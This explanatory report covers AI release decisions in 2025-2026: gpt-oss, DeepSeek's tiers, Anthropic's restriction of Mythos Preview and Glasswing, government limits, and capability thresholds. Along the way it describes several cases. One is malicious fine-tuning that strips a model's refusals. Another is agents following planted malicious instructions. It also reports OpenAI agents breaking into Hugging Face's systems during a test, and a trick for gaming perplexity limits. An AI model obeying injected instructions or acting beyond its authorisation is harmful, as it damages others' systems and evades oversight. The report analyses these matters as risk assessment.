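OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. An ordinary safety test would have told it little, because anyone can train away an open model's refusals. OpenAI therefore tried to do what a capable attacker would do. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the method, malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*:

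1. Train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.
2. Train it further in a dangerous field. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a threat, with web browsing. For hacking, they had it solve capture-the-flag puzzles in a programming environment.
3. Compare the result with the best closed and open models.

The altered gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below the High level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

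This is a much better test than asking an unaltered model for dangerous instructions and counting refusals. OpenAI also had more skill and computing power than most attackers. But "worst case" means the worst that one team managed before a deadline, and attackers can keep the weights for years and apply training methods that don't exist yet. The comparison with other open models, like OpenAI's reasoning in 2019, also relies on a baseline that rises as stronger models are released. The prediction has probably held in this case, if only because Chinese companies have since released stronger open models, so attackers have little reason to choose gpt-oss.

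### Open models by late 2026

If open models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, as the Singapore consensus estimated, an ability that first appears in a closed model in April 2026 will be available to everyone through open models between July 2026 and April 2027. The gap varies even within hacking, as Kimi K3's uneven test results show.

The clearest documented misuse of open-weight models involves images rather than text. Transformer reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned out after its release to be able to generate sexual images of children, and that the model kept circulating after it was removed from the original site. There are few documented cases for language models, but that would be true even if misuse were common. OpenAI found the propaganda operations of 2024 because they used accounts on its own servers, and a developer has no such record when someone runs an open model on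 their own computer. Having few documented cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for hosted ones.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open models, which are cheap, capable and easy to adapt, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and predicted that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. Their concern is the risk to a model's own users, for which there is some evidence. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as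 likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The proposed ban would address that risk but would not stop criminals from downloading the models.

### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that for the first time stated when it would not release a model's weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers separately for each area, so a model can be in the lowest tier for biology and the highest for hacking. A fuller summary by the Chinese journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the conditions:

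| Tier | The model's level in that area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against fixed "red lines", strict protective measures, possibly a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At the frontier or above | The analysis must also show a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

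DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service, since people who download the weights don't get those filters. The red lines come from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation.

The tiers turn the marginal-risk argument into a rule. If another company releases a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model that was in L2 drops to L1, because withholding it would now achieve less. The red lines add a fixed baseline to this relative rule, but they apply only from L2 upwards. If a careless rival releases an open model well past a red line, every DeepSeek model below that level falls into L1, and DeepSeek can release it without checking the red lines. The rule's strictness therefore depends on the least careful company with a leading open model. At least some of DeepSeek's competitors are also taking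 precautions. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report from 观察者网, notes that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek follows the policy. The company decides what margin is sufficient and records its reasons internally. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its own management and teams, who can invite outside experts. In its favour, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results in November. It is also uncertain whether the conditions are in force, because 观察者网 found on 4 December, the day after the document was published, that it had disappeared from DeepSeek's website.

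## How the restriction of Claude Mythos Preview turned out

DeepSeek's conditions apply only to weights, so it could still host a model it considers too dangerous to publish. Anthropic went further in April 2026 and kept the public from using Claude Mythos Preview at all. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the decision with the handling of GPT-2, but points out that OpenAI acted on a general worry in 2019, whereas Anthropic feared one particular kind of harm. Anthropic's prediction is therefore easier to check than OpenAI's.

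### What Anthropic claimed and predicted

Anthropic claimed in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview could outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which let an attacker crash a machine remotely, had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

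*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These results somewhat overstate the danger to Firefox users, because the test left out the sandbox that normally contains a hijacked web page, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. But Mythos Preview still beat the older models after Anthropic removed those two flaws.

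Anthropic warned that if such abilities spread to careless or hostile users, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they had from earlier automated testing tools, but thought attackers might gain the advantage in the short run if laboratories released such models carelessly. Mowshowitz wrote that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would cause chaos.

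On timing, the announcement said only that it would "not be long" before others had similar abilities. The technology site Yaabot reports that Anthropic estimated 6 to 18 months. Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic didn't state the probability or amount of harm it expected, so nobody can score its forecast of harm numerically.

Anthropic did make some of its claims about the model's abilities checkable. It published hashes of its reports on unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can work backwards from it to the document or write a different document that produces the same code. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the company already had it in April.

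### A voluntary restriction

Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. The company wrote in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it had assessed the risks from known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research, but not from hacking by users. It judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from novel weapons would remain low even after a general release.

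The thresholds described earlier therefore played no part in Anthropic's best-known decision to withhold a model. This could be a sign that the company will do more than its rules require. But there is no agreed test for when a voluntary restriction should end, and Anthropic could have dropped this one at any time without breaking its policy.

Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of how a much more capable model changed the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic published the discussion later than the policy allowed.

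### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, Apple, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

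The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored use for suspicious requests but did not block them, because defenders also need to write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Partners could search and repair their own products privately. For open-source software, which anybody may read and volunteers often maintain, Anthropic did the searching itself. It planned to proceed in this order:

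1. Many copies of the model search a project, each concentrating on a different file and running the program to check its suspicions.
2. Another copy reviews each report and discards trivial ones.
3. An outside security firm reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. The project's maintainers receive a private report, with a suggested repair if Anthropic has one.
5. The maintainers write and release a fix, normally within 90 days.
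6. Anthropic publishes the details after users have had time to install it.

Only the first two steps went as fast as the model could work. By the launch, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. In its policy on *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Anthropic promised not to send a project large numbers of reports without first trying to agree on a manageable pace.

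### What defenders found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. There is some outside support for a large effect. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, and found that they were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The accounts of individual organisations and projects vary more:

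| Organisation or project | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Mozilla | Fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier; none were of a new kind |
| Cloudflare | Found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than human testers |
| Palo Alto Networks | Did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, using several companies' models |
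| AWS | Found further improvements to some of its best-tested code |
| curl, a data-transfer program | Received five findings; one was a low-severity vulnerability and four were false positives |

The four companies in the table took part in a project that Anthropic was paying for, and outsiders could not inspect most of their findings. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had less reason to speak favorably of Mythos Preview, and he saw no evidence that it found problems any better than the AI tools curl had used before. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) is slightly more favorable, counting one of the four false positives as a real bug but not a security problem.

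But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left. A later scan of radare2, a program for analysing software, had a different result. Its maintainer, who goes by pancake, had already repaired everything that OpenAI's security programme found. He then signed up for a scanning service that Anthropic opened to open-source projects in October. Two weeks later he received 372 reports, and he spotted no false positives among them (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). He maintains over a million lines of code mostly alone, as a hobby, under a rule that known vulnerabilities must be fixed within 24 hours.

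### Better model or bigger search

Counts of vulnerabilities are a poor measure of the model, because organisations were also spending far more on looking for them. If a company finds 10 flaws by spending $10,000, it will find 36 by spending $36,000 at the same rate, even if the model hasn't improved. That is an increase of 260%, almost exactly what Epoch AI saw in May.

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. At that price, the $100 million in credits would pay for about 5,000 such searches. A fair test would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget and the same code. Without such a test, Epoch AI leaves open how much better Mythos Preview is than older models at finding vulnerabilities.

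The Firefox figures come closest to a comparison over time. Wiblin reports in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025, about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it was using Opus 4.6 with new search software, and 423 in April, after it had tested Mythos Preview. He concludes that the search software and the new model both made a large difference. That is plausible, but Mozilla also had over 100 developers working on the problem by then, so even these figures don't isolate the model's effect.

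The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. This is good evidence that recognising such flaws did not require a frontier model. It doesn't show that the small models would have found them on their own, since recognising a flaw somebody has already located is much easier than searching a whole program for one.

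False alarms also matter more in a real search. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions (small units of code) and 20 are faulty. A model that recognises 18 of those but also flags 5% of the sound ones produces about 5,000 false alarms, which people then have to check. If it flagged only 0.1% of the sound ones, there would be about 100. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in discovery is that it reduces false alarms. It is so good at writing exploits that it can confirm a suspected flaw is real before a person sees it.

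AISLE's result weakens the argument that Mythos Preview should be restricted because it can find flaws, since attackers could already use small models to look for them. Anthropic's main concern, though, was that the model could write exploits, and the result has little bearing on that.

### How many flaws maintainers repaired

In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) relayed the first public totals for open-source software in May. Garrity reviewed the totals in September, and Anthropic (2026) published the latest ones on its dashboard on 2 November.

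| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | Not given | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Between May and November, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by just over three. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. These totals include flaws found by other Claude models. Anthropic has since stopped counting many duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the real number of reports was somewhat higher.

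In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release in detail. Anthropic had explained the low number by saying that most reports were less than 90 days old, some patches went uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation can now be tested, because the 90 days had run out for every May report by 20 August. Even if all 421 patches counted by September had dealt with May reports, they would cover only 26% of the 1,596 reports. Some of the others needed no patch, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the May reports without an independent check. Overload still looks like the larger problem, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

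A lower figure of 217 repairs, rather than 629, circulated in November. Poireault (2026) reported it in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, taking the number from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. Neither number measures the whole project, because both leave out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products.

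VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is harder to dismiss. Anthropic says outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that was only about a sixth of the total. A confirmed finding can also be a duplicate or something the maintainer sees no need to fix. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Of 34 later reports that curl published, its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine.

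Companies that own their code repaired it much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, more than three times the number of open-source patches on the November dashboard. Having engineers to write and ship repairs seems to have mattered more than having the most capable model. The early access therefore helped large companies a good deal and volunteers much less, although volunteers maintain software that many of those companies use.

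### The dispute over exaggeration

The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the risk was credible. He confirmed that the code repaired in OpenBSD was 27 years old. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer, who said that AI-written security reports had changed from junk to real findings about a month earlier. That change supports Willison's view that the software industry needed time to prepare, but it also suggests that models already on the market were finding serious flaws before most people had heard of Mythos.

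The AI critic Gary Marcus guessed that the danger was "probably not as bad as they say", since outsiders could not test the model or see how much people had helped it. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he nevertheless credited Anthropic with restraint. He mainly concluded that governments should oversee releases, because the public cannot tell a sincere warning from marketing.

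Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told viewers in April that Mythos could "break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the claim. Finding a serious flaw in an operating system doesn't guarantee that the model can combine enough flaws to take over a well-protected machine, and iPhones are especially hard to break into. He thought there was a 50% chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities, but stood by his broader warning that AI had become a very serious matter for computer security.

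These people were partly arguing about different claims. The evidence is strong for a jump in exploit-writing but mixed for a jump in discovery. Nobody has shown that Mythos Preview could break into almost any computer.

Critics also pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several tests. OpenAI released it to the public and no catastrophe followed, so they concluded that Anthropic could have released its model too. But the two models were about four months of progress apart on Epoch AI's hacking index, which undermines the claim that they were equally capable, although the ranges around the two estimates overlap.

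Wiblin suggests other possible reasons for the lack of a visible catastrophe. OpenAI's safeguards may have worked, attackers may have been slow to change their methods, or most break-ins may have gone unnoticed. The release of GPT-5.5 is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without filters, but better evidence that a developer could release a somewhat weaker model behind safeguards without immediate disaster. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic could probably have done the same with Mythos behind strict filters.

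He adds that if GPT-5.5 really was as good, people should worry more, because the ability was spreading faster than they had thought. That is a good reason to repair software quickly. It would also mean that withholding Mythos Preview achieved very little, since attackers could have tried to get around GPT-5.5's safeguards instead.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once it could block their most dangerous outputs. On 22 May, it wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the company extended Glasswing beyond the first 50 or so partners in early June. On 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

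Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The main difference, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), is that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers in Fable 5's place when filters detect a risky request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities. According to *Behold Mythos!*, users see a message when this happens, and Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help it detect misuse. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

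A test by Irregular, in which models have to carry out a complete attack, gives a rough estimate of how much the switch to Opus 4.8 protects. Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. If the filters catch an attacker's request, the attacker gets a model that succeeded less than half as often as Mythos 5, but attackers who get past the filters can still use Mythos 5.

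Anthropic thus released the model's general abilities but kept restricting its hacking ability. Ordinary customers gained most of what they had been missing, though some harmless requests went to the weaker model. Since the public never got an unfiltered version, the release did not test what Anthropic had predicted in April.

Within days of the release, a US government directive led Anthropic to disable both models, as Willison (2026) noted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 about two weeks later, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

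Anthropic continued to widen access for defenders. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive its findings without using the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. In October, it opened three levels of access to security professionals who could show that they qualified, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

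By then Anthropic had lost its lead over rivals in writing exploits. On 4 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test on which Mythos Preview had been the strongest model in May. The lead lasted at most five months, slightly less than the low end of the estimate Yaabot reports, so Anthropic was right that it had little time. At about the time the lead ended, open-source maintainers had patched 421 of the flaws Anthropic had found, and thousands more still needed to be checked or fixed.

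### Scoring the prediction

Anthropic's warning contained all four of the claims that make up a prediction of danger, and they have fared differently.

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: the model can find and exploit serious flaws | Published flaws, outside tests and partners' accounts | Right about exploits; size of the jump in discovery unknown |
| Sufficiency: this is enough to cause serious harm | Working exploits for real software; success on simulated networks without defenders | Likely for weakly defended targets; unproven for strong ones |
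| Use: attackers would have used it | The public never had the unfiltered model | Unknown |
| Defences: repairs would have come too late | Slow patching of open-source software | Plausible, but untested against real attacks |

The score for ability could still improve. Anthropic's dashboard now lists serious flaws in Linux, FreeBSD and OpenSSL, software that much of the internet relies on. The dashboard covers only open-source projects, so it cannot confirm the claim about every major operating system, since Windows is not open source.

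The most worrying evidence of sufficiency is an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. But they were software engineers at an AI company, so their success doesn't show how much the model would help an ordinary criminal. A trial with a control group, like those in biology, would show this, but Anthropic has not published one.

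VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and evidence that attackers had exploited only two of them, and it concluded that the talk of danger "isn't adding up". But a successful restriction would also produce a low rate of exploitation. Attackers had neither the model nor all of its findings, and Anthropic normally publishes a flaw only after the software's maintainers have had time to repair it.

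The evidence on defences favours Anthropic more than its critics usually acknowledge. They fairly cite the slow repairs as a failure of Glasswing, but the same delays suggest that most of the software would have been unrepaired if the model had been released publicly in April. Even when maintainers did act, they took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and users then had to install the patch. Nobody can know how many attackers would have exploited the delay, or how much faster maintainers would have worked under attack.

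GPT-6 Astra doesn't settle this either, because OpenAI released it with safeguards. A better test would be an open-weight model with the same skill at writing exploits, since users could remove any safeguards. Kimi K3 lacks that skill, having achieved full control on none of its 41 browser tasks. If open models stay 3 to 12 months behind, one with that skill should be released by April 2027. Defenders will have had a year to repair software by then.

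## Releases delayed or limited by companies and governments since June 2026

In April, Anthropic decided on its own to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. By late June the US government was approving customers for newer models, and by the end of November a company was delaying training as well as release.

| 2026 | Model | Who decided | What they limited | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | Use by foreign nationals; Anthropic switched both off for everyone | About two weeks, after which Mythos 5 returned for selected defenders only |
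| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | Access for everyone except about 20 approved customers | Five weeks at most |
| August | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Some training and internal work, then release | Four weeks |
| November | Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic's new frontier models | Anthropic | General release | No end date |

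### The government approves customers in June

A few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a Trump administration directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, was still offline that day.

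The stated danger was that hackers would use such models against important networks. Officials had worried about this since Anthropic's warning in April, but the evidence against Fable 5 was disputed. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action. The stronger model came back first, which is easier to understand if officials cared mainly about who the users were, since they can vet a short list of defenders but not the public. That explanation still leaves open Stamos's question of what Fable 5 could do that justified switching it off.

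OpenAI announced its own restriction on the same day. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". According to Stan, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

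OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and rated the model High, one level below Critical. It also admitted that the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools, and gave this as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. OpenAI did not want this kind of government approval to become "the long-term default". It made the model generally available in July.

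Representative Lori Trahan objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with no law or process behind them. OpenAI also did not name the customers, so outsiders could not tell whether the head start went to the people who most needed it. Volunteers who maintain free software, for example, gained the least from Anthropic's early access in April.

### Four weeks for GPT-6 Astra

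On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra, so its safety framework required more protection before work continued. According to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the stored weights and monitored every run in which the model acted as an agent. It stopped any Astra work that did not meet these conditions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI told the administration voluntarily, so this time the company made the decision.

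OpenAI said that attackers could use Astra to exploit unknown flaws or carry out whole attacks, and that the model could also take unauthorised actions without a malicious user. Only the first risk depends on release, and the second was already a concern because other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. According to Axios, Altman called that the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause some of its training.

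By 1 September, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, and had added protections against misuse and monitoring that could stop suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The article also reports OpenAI's claim that its ordinary production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, the problem was that OpenAI ran powerful agents internally with weaker protection than customers' copies had, and the solution was to extend existing safeguards to internal work. OpenAI released Astra on 4 September with its strongest hacking abilities limited. It acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems.

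GPT-6.1 was also delayed in late September. By November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2, so this delay held back its models by two months at most. One reader, in a forum comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), attributes OpenAI's slower autumn to safety problems and estimates the loss at about six weeks, but this figure is not from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's two delays in November

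On 30 November, Amodei announced two separate delays, which some news coverage treated as one. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks. It had also paused general release of new frontier models that were already trained, which pushed back some launches. The release pause has no set end date and will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests.

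Anthropic's reasons for the training delay and the release pause also differ. It delayed training to gain time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The reason for the release pause is more specific. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He did not publish the classifiers' results in that statement or say what standard they must reach, so outsiders cannot tell when the pause should end. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

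Anthropic's existing products stayed on sale. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to projects that included alignment. If 100 people spend six weeks on this work, the total is about eleven and a half person-years.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been due to spend its computing power on post-training anyway. A company could present such an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice, and the public cannot see the schedule. The staff transfers are evidence against this suspicion, because a company filling a natural gap would not need to take people off reinforcement learning. Anthropic's outside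 evaluators, who include METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, have roughly the same access as employees and could settle the question.

### What is voluntary and what is binding in the United States

The June executive order set out a voluntary review of models lasting up to 30 days. The government was already using this system when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, though officials had not finished the framework for it. A framework followed in August, but the government did not publish it, so the public can't hold developers or officials to it.

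A White House Accord on Super Intelligence and another executive order followed in September. Amodei says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

| Arrangement | Status | What happened in practice |
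|---|---|---|
| Review of up to 30 days, June | Voluntary | The government also asked for a limited release and approved the customers |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Binding | Anthropic switched off both models |
| Framework, August | Unpublished | Outsiders cannot check whether anyone follows it |
| Accord, September | Advocates steps by companies | Anthropic has admitted embedded evaluators |
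| State laws | Binding | Companies must disclose information, but do not need permission to release |

The cases in the first two rows are connected. OpenAI received its "request" within two weeks of the government forcing a rival's best models offline, and a company in that position would think hard before refusing. Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring licences for advanced models would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

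Few people on either side defend this arrangement. Those who fear government power dislike officials choosing customers without a law, while those who fear AI dislike that a company can decline a voluntary review. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and a coalition of other groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow. They asked for binding government standards and for compulsory independent audits, both before companies use models internally and before they release them. A law would partly address both complaints, because it would limit officials as well as developers.

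### Computing power as a legal limit

Existing laws that single out dangerous models mostly decide which ones to cover by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

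A common approximation for the number of operations in pretraining is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one.

The great advantage of this measure is that a developer knows the number before training starts, and neither weak testing nor clever behaviour by the model can change it. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model with the same ability as one that needs 10^26 operations today would then need an eighth of that in three years, and California's definition would no longer cover it. The threshold also covers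 many harmless models, which matters much more if the law stops a release than if it only requires paperwork.

### Test results as a limit

Company frameworks rely on tests because tests measure the abilities that people worry about, but the results can come too late. OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical by testing it after training, when the model could already have caused harm inside the company. Tests can also miss abilities, and a threshold as loosely worded as "Critical" leaves the tester a lot of discretion.

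Amodei still leans towards this approach. He wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach set capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Johnson, he prefers it to limits on computing power for AI research because it rewards companies for building safer technology, since a developer that improves its safeguards sooner can resume sooner. The AI Futures Project favours limits on computing power, which need less judgement. Its staff think nobody can yet assess safety well enough for a regulator to base the pace of AI development on it. Under Amodei's approach, a developer could persuade a regulator that its safeguards are better than they are, while limits on computing power treat careful and careless developers alike.

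### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed a measure that falls between these two. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a set standard. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It comes directly from the loss that developers already track during pretraining:

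perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 8 means a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely next tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the proposed limit is a minimum perplexity. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives about 6.7.

Perplexity is more closely connected to capability than the amount of computing is, because it also reflects better methods and data. Developers can also predict it from small training runs. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged: laboratories' figures are hard to compare, perplexity is detached from the tests that people act on, it does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

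An invented example illustrates the first difficulty. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 500, but one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their average losses are 2.0 and 2.5 per token, so their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, although neither model is better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts.

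Larsen and colleagues worry more about deliberate cheating. A developer could train an extremely capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give words containing that letter a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero would make its loss infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain suspicious models to bring out hidden ability.

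Larsen and colleagues also expect the same rapid catch-up as after a pause, because companies could keep discovering better methods while the limit was in place. A limit on pretraining might also have no effect, because today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that does research better than people. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve on.

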